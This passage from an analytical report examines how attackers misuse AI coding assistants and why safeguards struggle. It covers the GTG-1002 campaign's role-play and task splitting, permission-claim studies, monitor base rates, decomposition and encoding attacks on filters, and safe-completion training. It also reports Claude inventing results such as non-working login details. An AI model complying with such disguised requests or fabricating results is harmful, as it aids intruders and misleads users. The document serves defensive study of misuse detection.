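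The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security companies and were testing their clients' defences. Their software also divided the attack into small technical tasks, each of which looked legitimate on its own, and gave them to separate copies of Claude. Anthropic calls the role-play "the key" to getting Claude to take part. But the operators used both methods together, so we can't tell from this case how well either would have worked alone.

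Keeping the parts of the task separate may have helped GTG-1002, because each copy of Claude had less information about the whole operation. When Yang and colleagues led models through a task step by step in a single conversation, the share of full answers fell from 74% to 57%, and many of the new refusals referred to the earlier dialogue.

Anthropic reports that the sustained activity eventually triggered detection. The company then spent ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as it found them. It does not say how many requests Claude refused. Even when Claude complied, it sometimes invented results, including login details that did not work.

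### Why claims of permission seem to work for attackers

In the competition data, by contrast, models refused 21.8% of the prompts that mentioned permission or the competition, and 11.6% of the others. They refused 50% of the prompts that contained both such a claim and an attack-related word, although the published rates imply that there were only about ten of these.

Campbell and colleagues suggest two reasons. A claim of permission may alert the model that the request is sensitive, or the model may have learned that attackers make such claims. If the library's programmer says she is authorized to test the website, she also tells the model that her request might need authorization.

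To check whether the claims caused the refusals, the researchers had a model rewrite prompts to remove the claims, and the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. However, they describe the rewritten prompts as ones that models had refused. If they resubmitted only those prompts, the rate could not have risen, and some prompts would probably have succeeded on a second attempt without any changes. The paper does not report resubmitting the unchanged prompts for comparison.

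Unlike the competition data, the attackers' logs don't compare prompts with and without a claim of permission. Even in the competition, models answered 78% of the prompts that included a claim, so someone who read only those exchanges would conclude that claiming permission usually works. Talos' finding that models often complied after a claim is therefore consistent with the competition data, and neither shows that attackers needed the claim.

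| Evidence | Users and models | With a claim of permission | Comparison without the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campbell and colleagues | Student defenders, three chat models from 2024 | More refusals | Yes, but mostly of different prompts |
| Saebo and colleagues | Benchmark tasks, five recent models | Depends on the model | Yes, of the same tasks |
| Cisco Talos | Suspected attackers, coding assistants | Often compliance | No |
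| Anthropic | GTG-1002, Claude Code | Compliance until detection | No |

The benchmark provides the cleanest comparison. Saebo and colleagues took 50 of their tasks and added one of four introductions, in which the user claimed to be a student, a member of the software's own security team, a hired tester or a researcher evaluating the model. Three models hardly changed their behaviour. Claude Opus 5.5 became more cautious, complying with 27 to 37 of 73 lower-risk requests, depending on the introduction, compared with 39 without one. GPT-5.6 Terra became more compliant, refusing 16 to 39 of 77 higher-risk requests, compared with 42 without an introduction. Saebo and colleagues ran each version only once, so some of the smaller changes could be chance, though the largest are harder to dismiss.

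Differences between models could therefore account for some of the conflict. The students used chat models from 2024, and the attackers mostly used later coding assistants. The tasks also differed, since each student asked one question, whereas an attacker might direct an assistant for days. Jones, Dziemian and colleagues (2026), in *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents*, asked eight models to test websites for flaws and found that small details of a task can greatly affect whether a model refuses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 always refused when a crude practice page appeared at a real website's address, but never refused when the researchers blended more realistic pages into real websites.

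Persistence also makes attackers look more successful. Suppose a model refuses a certain request 70% of the time. A student who asks once will probably get a refusal, which will appear in the competition data. An attacker who asks five times has an 83% chance of getting at least one answer if the attempts are independent, and a case study will probably report that the model complied.

Real attempts are not independent, though. Yang and colleagues inserted invented replies into a conversation before asking an ambiguous security question. The share of full answers fell from 75% to 58% when those replies showed the model refusing the same question earlier, and rose to 81% when they showed it agreeing. Repeating a refused request in the same conversation may achieve less than the calculation suggests. But a user whose assistant has cooperated all week may get more help than a new user asking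 a first question, whether or not they claim to have permission.

Selection also affects the Talos and Anthropic reports. A criminal whose assistant refused every request would have no project for Talos to find, or would have built it with another model. Anthropic's case studies likewise cover operations that had some success. The competition data, by contrast, includes both failures and successes.

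Claiming permission probably both marks a request as sensitive and gives the model a reason to comply. The claim can therefore cause a refusal if the model would otherwise have answered, or an answer if it would otherwise have refused. Models mostly answered the students' requests without any such claim, so adding one could do little good and some harm. Attackers presumably asked more often for things that a model would refuse, so their claims could help more often. Persistence and selection then make the claims look more effective than they were.

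GPT-5.6 Terra's behaviour fits this explanation, but Opus 5.5's fits it less well. Opus 5.5 refused nearly half of the lower-risk requests that had no introduction, so introductions had plenty of room to increase its compliance, yet they made it more cautious. Perhaps its filters flag any such story as suspicious. A proper test would send attackers' real requests to several models many times, with and without the claims, which none of these studies did.

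Models seem to use information about permission more readily to refuse requests than to help with them. *SudoBench* (2026) tests agents on pairs of requests, one authorized and one not. When agents were told who was allowed to do what, they refused 86% of the unauthorized requests, up from 40% without that information. But they completed only 61% to 63% of the authorized requests, with or without it. Some refused because the data was sensitive. Verifying users' permission might therefore help defenders less than one would hope, unless developers also train models to act on that permission.

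### What the records leave out

Only the competition study gives a refusal rate for a known set of real requests, and it covers one event and three old models. The attackers' records show that safeguards sometimes fail against simple lies. They can't show how often, because nobody has published how many harmful requests attackers made or how many the models refused.

Larger collections have the same limitation. *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic selected them from the accounts it banned that year because it had enough detail about what their users did. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic warns that its latest case studies are notable or novel examples, not typical misuse.

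That report covers December 2025 to August 2026 and mentions no malicious cyber activity on Fable or the Mythos models. Anthropic credits the models' safeguards for this. The result is mildly encouraging, but the public had access to Fable for only about two months of that period, and Anthropic can count only the misuse it detects.

Stolen accounts make misuse harder to notice. One activist ran a month-long hacking campaign against European political organisations using only stolen access keys. His tools mixed his requests with those of the keys' owners, so a reviewer would have seen an established customer doing a little more work than usual. A truthful description of a user's work can also mislead. An extortionist in the same report claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two of the companies he had broken into. If he had, he could truthfully have told a model that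 he took part in bug bounty programmes.

Plain requests like "fix this code" are probably the hardest to find in any of these records. Investigators recognize attackers by details such as a named target, stolen data or an obviously false story, and a bare request to repair public code contains none of these. Developers could roughly estimate how common such requests are by reviewing the accounts they have banned and counting the earlier requests that gave no hint of a harmful purpose. The count would still miss attackers who never gave themselves away.

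## How much a request's text can reveal about its purpose

Better training could help a monitor notice faint clues to the purpose of a plainly worded request, but only if the text contains them. Bayes' rule shows how much even a perfect reader could learn from the text.

### What a flag is worth

The rule is simplest in terms of odds. If one request in 10,000 is malicious, the odds of malice are 1 to 9,999 before anyone reads it. Reading it changes them like this:

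Odds of malice after reading = odds before reading × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely an attacker is to send a given text than a legitimate user is. If a text makes up 5% of attackers' requests and 0.1% of everyone else's, the ratio is 50, which raises the odds that the sender is an attacker from about 1:10,000 to about 1:200. The text is strong evidence of an attack, but the user is still probably harmless because so few users are attackers.

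A monitor's flag also has a likelihood ratio, which is the monitor's recall divided by its false-positive rate. The table compares two monitors for the same invented service, which receives a million requests a day, 100 of them malicious. Both monitors have a false-positive rate of 1%. The weaker one has a recall of 25%, about the same as Qwen3Guard's before retraining on the softly worded requests that Gemma answered.

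| Illustrative result | 90% recall | 25% recall |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious requests flagged | 90 | 25 |
| Malicious requests missed | 10 | 75 |
| Harmless requests flagged | 9,999 | 9,999 |
| Likelihood ratio of a flag | 90 | 25 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 0.9% | 0.25% |
| Odds of malice if there is no flag | 1 to 98,990 | 1 to 13,199 |

More than 99% of the flags are wrong in both cases. A request that passes the weaker monitor is also only slightly less suspicious than an unchecked one.

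Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this argument to programs that watch computer networks for break-ins. Axelsson imagined a small network that logs a million records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. Even if a detector caught all 20 and wrongly flagged only one harmless record in 100,000, a third of its alarms would be false. If it caught only 70% of the intrusive records, the share of correct alarms would fall from 66% to 58%. If it caught all 20 but flagged one harmless record in 1,000, the share would fall to about 2%, and Axelsson expected staff to start ignoring the alarms well before it got that low.

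The better monitor in the table would need a false-positive rate of about one in 11,000 for half of its flags to be correct. Developers can get closer to that rate by sending flagged requests to a slower, more careful check. But if that check reads the same text, it can only use the clues in it.

### When attackers and programmers write the same words

The library's programmer and the woman who wants to see her neighbour's record might paste the same code and ask what is wrong with it. If attackers and legitimate users are equally likely to send a text, its likelihood ratio is 1, and reading it doesn't change the odds that the sender is an attacker. A more intelligent model couldn't tell the two people apart from their requests either, because the requests are identical.

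Suppose that 1% of each group in the example sends an identical request to repair some public code. Blocking that request would stop one attacker and turn away 9,999 legitimate users. Blocking it at random half the time would halve both numbers on average, but the ratio of legitimate users to attackers blocked would stay the same.

If all 100 attackers learned to use this request, its likelihood ratio would rise to 100, and blocking it would stop them all. Even then, 99% of the people blocked would be legitimate users.

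A larger safety margin, such as the one Anthropic gave Fable 5, catches more attackers if their requests tend to look slightly more suspicious than other people's, but it can't distinguish an attacker from another user who sends the same text.

Real debugging requests are rarely identical because people paste in different code, which can itself be evidence about the user. A company's private code suggests that the user works there, although they might have stolen it. Public code reveals little about who is asking. The likelihood ratio of a plain debugging request is therefore probably close to but not exactly 1, though nobody seems to have measured it on real traffic.

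Human experts also have difficulty judging a request's purpose from its text. Three cybersecurity specialists who reviewed 300 candidate questions for Yang and colleagues needed to discuss their ratings, because how to classify a dual-use question often depended on permission or operational details that the question left out. Linder and colleagues conclude that nobody can reliably deduce a user's intention from the request alone. *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent* (2026) agrees that this is true when requests are identical, but points out that a model may still be able to give a limited answer that is safe and useful.

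### Why fixing a flaw involves finding it

Developers can't avoid judging purpose by allowing code repair, which sounds defensive, and forbidding vulnerability searches, which sound like preparation for an attack. A model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, and anyone who compares the code before and after can see what changed. A model that repairs whatever it is given will therefore reveal flaws to users who aren't allowed to ask for them. Moussouris argued on Luta Security's website that nobody can remove a model's ability to find flaws without making it worse at fixing bugs.

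The argument is strongest when the user doesn't know where the flaw is. If the library's programmer says which check is missing and asks for the two lines that restore it, the model doesn't have to find anything. A developer could allow such repairs and still forbid open-ended searches for flaws, but that rule would also block many ordinary debugging requests, because people often ask for help when they can't find the fault themselves.

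A repair also reveals less than a security report, because the user may have to work out which change mattered. This slows down an inexperienced attacker more than an expert. Forbidding a model to look for vulnerabilities while letting it fix them may therefore hinder attackers somewhat, but it probably does least to stop experts, who are a developer's main concern.

Anthropic's published rules suggest that it has moved away from a ban on finding vulnerabilities, at least for some models. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, The Hacker News (2026) reported that the model's cybersecurity classifier covered offensive tasks in general, not only exploit development. Fable refused to review Amazon's code, which shows that the safeguards stopped at least some searches for flaws. According to a later Anthropic help page, all users of its generally available models can look for vulnerabilities in their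 own source code and patch known issues, but its classifiers may interrupt attempts to validate an exploit.

A model can't tell from a request's text whether the code belongs to the user, and with open-source software the question of ownership hardly makes sense.

### The further steps to an attack

Linder and colleagues compare four requests about the same private codebase that come progressively closer to an attack. They consider a check for syntax errors useless to an attacker and a search for common vulnerabilities a minimal contribution. Writing exploits for those vulnerabilities would do the main technical work of an attack, and finding targets and running the exploits against them would do most of the remaining work.

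A restriction should work better at these later steps because fewer legitimate users need them. Almost every programmer asks for bugs to be fixed, but only some security specialists ask for working exploits, so the likelihood ratio is higher and the restriction refuses fewer legitimate users for each attacker it refuses. It still blocks some of those specialists' legitimate work. According to IT Brief New Zealand, Anthropic blocks penetration testing on Fable 5 along with exploit development, although companies pay for such tests to improve their defences.

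In early 2026, exploiting software flaws was also harder for models than finding them. Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.6 try to exploit flaws in the Firefox browser several hundred times, at a cost of about $4,000. It succeeded twice, and only in a test environment without some of the browser's normal protections. Finding the flaws had cost about a tenth as much. InfoQ (2026) reported Anthropic's warning that this gap was unlikely to last, and later that year GPT-6 Astra got full marks on ExploitBench. Developers can no longer count on exploitation being too hard for models, so they have to rely on safeguards to prevent misuse.

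It is hard to distinguish a repair from an exploit when the test for a patch also works as a proof of concept, as may have happened in Amazon's test. Distinguishing them also achieves little if attackers can get the same exploit from other models, as Anthropic found they could in that case.

An authorized test is easier to distinguish from an attack when the model runs the exploit itself than when it only writes the code. To run the exploit, the model has to connect to a particular machine, and somebody could check whether the machine's owner has agreed to a test. A model that only writes code for the user to run elsewhere never connects to the target, so a restriction on unauthorized use protects mainly against agents that carry out the attack themselves.

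### The limits of filtering by meaning

If the wording is a poor guide, a filter might instead judge what the code or the answer means. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) examines how far this could go, starting with Rice's theorem, a 1953 result about what programs can determine about other programs. The theorem implies that no filter can correctly decide, for every program it might read, whether the program's behaviour is of a forbidden kind.

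The theorem limits only the worst case, so a filter could still judge most ordinary code correctly. The theorem also assumes a computer with unlimited memory, and Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't strictly apply to real machines. In practice, though, attackers don't choose ordinary code, and antivirus companies have struggled for decades with programs designed to hide what they do.

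Their other result concerns filters that read only the answer. If a model can encode a forbidden answer in a way that the user can reverse, the encoded text keeps the same meaning. A filter that can't reverse the encoding can't rule out that a harmless-looking answer is a forbidden one in encoded form. To guarantee that it stops every forbidden answer, it would have to block all answers.

The proof requires a model that follows encoding instructions reliably and a filter that has no access to those instructions. The result is weaker for real systems, which can read the request as well as the answer. Glukhov and colleagues also leave out methods that read a model's activations. The proof doesn't explain "fix this code", which involved no encoding, but it shows that reading for meaning instead of keywords doesn't remove every limit on filtering.

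Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, for some models, attackers can easily construct harmful prompts that no prompt filter with a realistic amount of computing power can distinguish from harmless ones. The proof doesn't establish that this is true of today's commercial models.

Even a filter that analyzed every program perfectly could not determine why someone wanted the code. It could determine that a patch repairs a library's website, but not whether the user will install the patch or look for an unpatched library website to attack.

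### Why dividing a task defeats a filter

Request segmentation, which splits a task across separate requests, makes its purpose even harder to detect. That purpose depends on the parts and how they fit together, but a filter that judges one request at a time evaluates only a single part, which may be harmless and useful to many people. The attacker keeps the plan private and combines the answers elsewhere, so the complete harmful task never passes through the filter.

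Glukhov and colleagues recognize that segmentation has practical limits, because the attacker needs to know which parts to ask for and how to combine them. At the extreme, a model could supply every letter of a forbidden text, but only someone who already knew the text could put them in order. Segmentation therefore helps most when an attacker understands the overall task but lacks the skill or time for some of its parts.

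In a follow-up, *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) measured what an attacker learns from a set of answers. Their score is the attacker's final confidence in the correct answer multiplied by the logarithm of the ratio of final to initial confidence. With natural logarithms, a rise from 10% to 90% scores about 2, while a rise from 0.1% to 0.9% scores about 0.02 because the attacker still has very little confidence in the correct answer.

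In one experiment, researchers tested whether a small model could answer questions about hazardous biology and chemistry by sending innocuous questions to a larger model. Llama Guard 3 checked both the questions and the larger model's replies. This method gave the small model more information than a conventional jailbreak did in all four comparisons, although one difference was too small to be statistically reliable. It also triggered fewer flags.

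A developer could limit the leakage by randomly withholding answers, but legitimate users would lose answers too. Suppose the most revealing answer would leak 1 unit and the developer will tolerate 0.5 units over ten questions. If the leaks add up, each question has an allowance of 0.05 units, so the service can answer only one in 20 of the most revealing requests. Legitimate users lose 95% of the value of those answers. A more sophisticated method might do better, but Glukhov, Han and their colleagues also prove a general bound. The more closely a legitimate user's question resembles what the attacker wants to know, the less useful a leak-limiting service can be to that user.

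Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, calculated this tradeoff for tasks that can be split into separate requests. A defender can stop a task by blocking any one necessary part, and blocking the part that the fewest legitimate users want disrupts the fewest of them. Let D be the number of legitimate requests for each task's least-wanted part, added up over all the tasks, and B the number of legitimate requests that the defender is willing to block. If nothing distinguishes the attacker's requests from legitimate ones and each gets only one attempt, the lowest success rate the defender can guarantee on the attacker's best task is 1 − B/D, or zero once B reaches D. For example, if D is 1,000 and the defender blocks 100 legitimate requests, the attacker still succeeds 90% of the time.

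They then built 91 programming tasks that models refuse when asked directly, and collected 11,393 legitimate requests for the same parts. Stopping a quarter of the tasks meant blocking at least 2.2% of those requests, and stopping them all meant blocking 17.5%. None of the practical defences they tested did nearly this well. Among defences that blocked no more than 1% of the legitimate requests for the same parts and no more than 0.5% of unrelated requests, the best let 97.6% of the attacks succeed.

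When Sun and colleagues gave one defence an exact list of what every request would provide, it stopped all the attacks but also blocked 22% of the matching legitimate requests. Better understanding of the requests therefore didn't solve the problem. Some scoring methods at first seemed excellent at telling attackers from other users, until the researchers noticed that the legitimate requests all began with the same template. Without that template, the methods did little better than guessing.

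The researchers deliberately made the text uninformative by assigning the attacker's role at random among requests for the same part. Their experiment therefore shows how much worse the outcome is when attackers write like everyone else, not how often real attackers manage to do so.

### Evidence from outside the message

A service usually has more information than the latest message, such as the account's history, the user's verified identity, the system being worked on or the order of earlier requests. Under Bayes' rule, each independent piece of evidence multiplies the odds of a given purpose by its likelihood ratio, so several weak clues can together provide strong evidence.

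The identical repair request had odds of malice of 1 to 9,999. In an invented example, attackers who send it are five times as likely as other users to have a new account, four times as likely to paste in code from software they don't maintain, and 50 times as likely to have sent the same request about dozens of unrelated programs that week. If these clues were independent, together they would raise the odds to about 1 to 10. Most users who fit this description would still be legitimate, perhaps volunteers who look for flaws in open-source projects. Multiplying the clues also exaggerates the suspicion because they overlap, since someone who asks about dozens of unrelated programs almost certainly doesn't maintain them all.

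Evidence can also suggest that a user is legitimate. If legitimate users were 50 times as likely as attackers to pass an identity check, passing it would lower the chance that a user is an attacker from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 500,000. Anthropic uses such checks to decide who may develop exploits with its models.

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) tests whether combining evidence from several accounts improves detection. The system scores each request for suspicion and groups it with similar requests from other accounts. When a group looks suspicious enough, a model reads the related conversations together. With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, the system caught 65.8% of the attacks and wrongly refused something in 1.47% of harmless conversations. The best ordinary monitor caught 55% at the same false-positive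 rate.

This is a useful improvement, but it shrank as harmless traffic grew very large. A false-positive rate of 1.47% would also wrongly flag about 14,700 of every million harmless conversations, affecting their users unless slower checks cleared most of them.

Six testers then spent two months attacking the system, sometimes by presenting the work as ordinary code review or debugging. The system flagged these attempts more often as related activity built up across sessions, but a longer history within one conversation improved detection only at first. The results are encouraging for detecting disguised debugging requests. However, the testers kept trying variations on a harmful task, and an attacker who sends one plain request gives the system no related activity to use.

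The usefulness of account history also depends on how reliably accounts can be linked to people. Sun and colleagues found that when legitimate users kept recognizable accounts and attackers always arrived with new ones, an ideal defender could stop every attack while blocking 0.8% of the matching requests, assuming attackers had one attempt per part. Attackers who could try twice succeeded 37% of the time, and those who could try 16 times succeeded 92% of the time. Verified identities or a charge for new accounts would make repeated attempts harder, though an attacker with stolen accounts could avoid both.

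### The price in privacy and mistakes

These checks require AI developers to keep more information about their users and to compare each person's work with that of other users. Security work is often confidential, so a company that has just found a serious flaw may not want an AI developer to store the details. The developer's records would also be attractive to thieves. Sun and colleagues mention credentials that prove something about a user without revealing the user's identity. These might reduce the problem, but they didn't test any.

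Errors are also more serious when a company judges an account instead of a message. A programmer who gets one mistaken refusal can ask a colleague for help, but one whose account the company wrongly classifies as dangerous may lose the tool for weeks. Pooling requests across accounts can help the company detect an attacker who spreads requests over several of them, but it can also make unrelated people look like one attacker.

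A company can wait for more evidence before responding to a sign of trouble. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes rules for how long to wait after an alarm, because acting on every alarm is expensive and ignoring them all makes the system useless. Waiting also gives a real attacker more time, so it suits a request to repair code better than an attempt to break into a hospital's computers.

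Collecting more information is also harder to justify for ordinary debugging than for exploits. An identity check before every code repair would burden nearly all the programmers who use a model, few of whom are attackers. A check before the model builds a working exploit would affect far fewer people, and many of them have an employer or client who can vouch for them, though independent researchers may have neither.

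## Judging the answer or the technical content instead of the intent

A developer that can't find out why someone is asking can still estimate how much harm an answer would do if misused. OpenAI adopted this approach for GPT-5 in August 2025. Its older refusal training had depended heavily on the user intent implied by a request's wording.

Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, illustrate the problem with two versions of a question about pyrotechnics. Both ask for the same information, but the second sounds slightly more suspicious. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 answered the first in full and flatly refused the second. In its chain of thought, o3 treated the first as a technical calculation and the second as a probable breach of OpenAI's rules on weapons.

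In response to the first version, GPT-5 instead declined to give the specific details, referred the user to safety standards and manufacturers' documents, and offered some safer kinds of help. The researchers picked this pair as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often o3 made such mistakes. They also don't show how GPT-5 responded to the second version.

### How safe-completion training works

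OpenAI's newer method, safe-completion, rewards the model for giving an answer that is both safe and helpful. It has two stages.

In the first stage, OpenAI gives a reasoning model a request and the written safety policy for that subject, and tells it to consult the policy before answering. The model can answer fully, refuse while suggesting alternatives, or give general guidance without operational details. Another model checks the answers against the policy, and OpenAI discards the unsafe ones. It then trains the new model on the remaining examples with the policy removed from the request, so that the new model learns to apply the policy in its chain of thought without being shown it.

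The second stage is reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, and two automated graders score each one from 0 to 1. The safety score, s, is 1 if the answer fully complies with the policy, 0 if it clearly or severely violates it, and somewhere in between for a minor violation. The helpfulness score, h, can be high if the answer does what the user asked, or if it helps in another way, such as by suggesting a safer alternative. The reward, r, is the product of the two scores:

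r = h × s

Suppose a user asks how to get into a library account after losing the password. The account may or may not be theirs. The table gives invented scores for four possible answers.

| Answer | Helpfulness (h) | Safety (s) | Reward (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions for getting around the login page | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| A bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| How to reset the password through the library | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.70 |
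| The same, plus a hint about a weakness in the reset page | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 |

The dangerous answer gets no reward, however helpful it is. The bare refusal gets little, so training encourages the model to give useful, safe answers instead. But the formula also allows some safety to be traded for helpfulness, and the last answer gets the highest reward even though it breaks the policy slightly. If the grader had given it 0.7 for safety, its reward would have been 0.63, and the fully compliant answer would have had the highest reward. The method therefore depends on how accurately the grader judges small violations.

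Whether a model judges the intent or the answer also depends on its policy. Under OpenAI's earlier rules on illegal activity, the model had to refuse requests that seemed to seek advice or instructions for wrongdoing. Under the new rules, it considers whether the answer would make a harmful act materially easier, for example by giving step-by-step guidance or helping to solve a problem. It may give a broad overview of how thieves steal cars, but not detailed instructions.

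The user's stated intent still matters when they clearly say they want to cause harm. The model should then refuse to give even general information that the policy otherwise allows. An attacker can avoid this rule by not mentioning the plan, but that should help them less than it would under refusal training, because the grader also penalizes dangerous answers to innocent-sounding requests.

### What the comparisons show

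Yuan and colleagues tested safe-completion training in two ways. In a controlled comparison, they trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini, one with refusal training and one with safe-completion. They kept the architecture, the amount of safety training and the rest of the training the same. In a production comparison, they tested o3 against GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5. Those models also differ in architecture, training data and general ability, any of which could explain a difference in safety.

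The researchers used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT conversations and collected four answers per prompt from each model. An automated grader classified each prompt as benign, dual-use or malicious. Graders then assessed whether each answer broke OpenAI's policy and, if it didn't, how helpful it was.

In the production comparison, GPT-5 was 9 percentage points safer than o3 on dual-use prompts and 10 points safer on malicious ones. In the controlled comparison, safety also improved on dual-use prompts but stayed about the same on benign and malicious ones. The safe-completion model did slightly worse on malicious prompts in the illegal-activity category, though the researchers think the additional failures were probably less severe.

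People then compared the models' answers to 2,000 prompts about illegal activity. Three to five reviewers saw each pair of answers without knowing which model wrote each one. They also didn't see OpenAI's policy, so their ratings are a useful check on graders that applied the company's own rules. The table shows the share of answers they rated safe or borderline safe, and how often they found each model's answer more helpful.

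| Comparison | Model | Rated safe | More helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled | Refusal training | 0.87 | 30% |
| Controlled | Safe-completion | 0.90 | 53% |
| Production | o3 | 0.85 | 32% |
| Production | GPT-5 Thinking | 0.90 | 56% |

The controlled result, a small improvement in safety and a large one in helpfulness, is the better evidence for the method. The production result, 0.90 against 0.85, shows that OpenAI's newer product was safer than its older one, but not how much of the improvement came from safe-completion.

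On 620 prompts related to biological risks, GPT-5 was substantially safer than o3. The grader rated the potential harm as moderate or high in 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers, compared with 42.7% of o3's. But in the controlled comparison, safe-completion improved helpfulness and only matched refusal training on safety, so other differences between o3 and GPT-5 may explain much of the gain in safety. Yuan and colleagues suggest another possibility, that stronger models learn safe-completion better.

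Comparing the automated helpfulness scores also takes some care because they cover only safe answers. If one model answers a difficult prompt unsafely and the other answers it safely but vaguely, the vague answer lowers only the second model's average. The human comparison avoids this problem because reviewers compare answers to the same prompt.

None of these results measures performance on computer security separately, because the published categories combine the cybersecurity prompts with other illegal activity. A model that has learned to give general answers about car theft might still struggle with code, where a useful answer usually has to be specific.

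### What OpenAI has changed since

OpenAI used safe-completion in every GPT-5 model, including the faster version that replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) credits the method for that model's better results on prompts about illegal activity, but the model did worse than GPT-4o on threatening hate speech and sexually exploitative content. This is another comparison between products, so it can't isolate the effect of safe-completion training.

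Later models can also edit files and run commands. OpenAI now checks whether both GPT-6 Astra's actions and its final response comply with OpenAI's policy. This matters because an agent could finish a harmful task and then write a safe summary of it. Since releasing GPT-5.5, the company has also added training environments, some based on real security-related use, in which models practise avoiding actions that would increase cyber risk.

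OpenAI applies a stricter boundary to higher-risk accounts, which rules out most of the dual-use security help that Astra's standard policy allows. The same answer can therefore be acceptable for one user and forbidden for another, so a method designed to judge the answer once again depends on evidence about the user.

OpenAI doesn't seem to have repeated the controlled comparison on a newer model. Its figures compare Astra with earlier products. In biology, for example, Astra's safety score on dual-use prompts was 0.970, up from 0.911 for GPT-5.6 Sol, while the share of benign requests it did not refuse fell from 98.9% to 97.8%. OpenAI had improved several parts of the training at once, including resistance to jailbreaks.

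The company's broader rules have changed less than their new layout might suggest. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, reorganizes them around five values, including harm minimization and faithfulness to human intent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice. (He is the blogger thezvi, who wrote about the Fable case.)

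### General answers can still be harmful

Safe-completion assumes that a model can often make an answer safe by leaving out the details. In *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works. They wrote 115 sets of prompts with the help of language models. Each set contains a benign, a dual-use and a malicious version of the same task, plus four paraphrases of the dual-use version. They tested 20 models from several companies.

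When models gave a general answer on the original topic of a dual-use prompt, the grader judged 58% of the answers unsafe, compared with 52% of direct answers. General answers sometimes revealed a useful mechanism or weak point even without step-by-step instructions. When models turned the request into a safer task and answered that in detail, the grader judged only 19% of the answers unsafe.

This doesn't prove that changing the task caused the improvement. Models may have given general answers to the riskiest prompts and found safer alternatives mostly for the easier ones. The figures also average over 20 models, many of them from companies other than OpenAI, so the 58% is not a failure rate for safe-completion training. But they show that a developer can't assume that a vague answer is safe.

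Wording also mattered. For about a quarter of the dual-use tasks, a typical model answered some phrasings safely and others unsafely. It answered all five phrasings safely for only 53% of the tasks.

GPT-5.4, which OpenAI trained with safe-completion, had the highest average score for answers both safe and helpful, but it was only 0.56 out of 1. To learn why models failed, the researchers showed each model the prompts it had answered unsafely and asked what kind of response would be appropriate. GPT-5.4 often chose a limited answer or a refusal, although it had originally given unsafe details. Meguimtsop and Acuna found a similar gap between recognizing research misconduct and refusing to help with it.

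Models were less likely to stay safe across all three versions of a task when users asked for an explanation or troubleshooting than when they asked for a plan or procedure. A step-by-step attack plan looks dangerous, but a diagnosis can be just as useful to an attacker and look harmless. Debugging is mostly diagnosis, so this result is relevant to requests to fix code, although the benchmark covers many subjects besides software.

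Claude Sonnet 4.6 did the grading, so the results call for some caution. In a check against human ratings, its severity scores for dual-use answers differed from people's by an average of 0.78 points on a 0-to-3 scale. People also disagreed with one another, but by less.

### Rating a request on five dimensions

A developer can also judge the technical content of the request before the model answers. Linder and colleagues, most of whom work at the security company Irregular, proposed a framework for doing this in February 2026. Under this framework, the developer considers what would happen if the model did everything the user requested, and ignores the reason the user gives.

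They developed it with security experts, who wrote benign, dual-use and malicious requests and rated them on several dimensions. The experts then looked for pairs of requests that had identical ratings but seemed to deserve different decisions. When they found one, they revised the definitions or added a dimension. They ended up with five dimensions.

Their main example is the cloud-storage request described earlier, in which the user asks a model to find and download files that probably contain passwords, then delete the activity logs. The table shows how the experts rated it.

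| Dimension | What it measures | Rating of the cloud-storage request |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack the model would carry out | Meaningful |
| Offensive risk | The likely harm if the user is an attacker | Medium |
| Technical complexity | The security expertise shown in the response | Low to moderate |
| Defensive benefit | How much the response could improve security | Limited |
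| Expected frequency among legitimate users | How often people ask for this in normal work | Low |

The three models refused this request only when its preamble was openly malicious. The framework's ratings don't depend on the preamble, so a developer using them would make the same decision about both versions, and these ratings are good reason to refuse both.

In a second example, the three models refused a request to get around technical barriers and collect users' posts from websites, which included phrases such as "reverse engineer" and "bypass rate limiting". They complied with the cloud-storage request, which was arguably more dangerous but used plainer language. The two tasks differ too much for the comparison to be a clean test of wording. The preamble test is cleaner, though the paper doesn't report repeated trials of it.

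The framework can also distinguish requests that look almost identical. Linder and colleagues compared two requests for ways to make software start automatically, one on a Windows computer and the other on network equipment. Three established systems for classifying attacks put both in the same category, but the experts rated the network request as riskier, more technically demanding and less common in legitimate work. Here a small change in wording should affect the decision because it changes what the user is asking for.

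The framework provides the ratings, and the developer decides how to weigh them and which requests to refuse. According to the paper, the strictest of its three sample policies would probably block many legitimate requests.

### From a syntax check to a complete attack

The researchers illustrate the four levels of offensive action contribution with the four requests about a private codebase described earlier. The next table adds a request for repairs, which they didn't rate on this dimension. The rating for the repair request and the likely responses under safe-completion are inferences from the published rules.

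| Request | Contribution to an attack | Likely response under safe-completion |
|---|---|---|
| Check for syntax errors | None or almost none | Full answer |
| Find common vulnerabilities | Minimal | Full answer in most cases |
| Find and repair vulnerabilities | Probably minimal | A patch |
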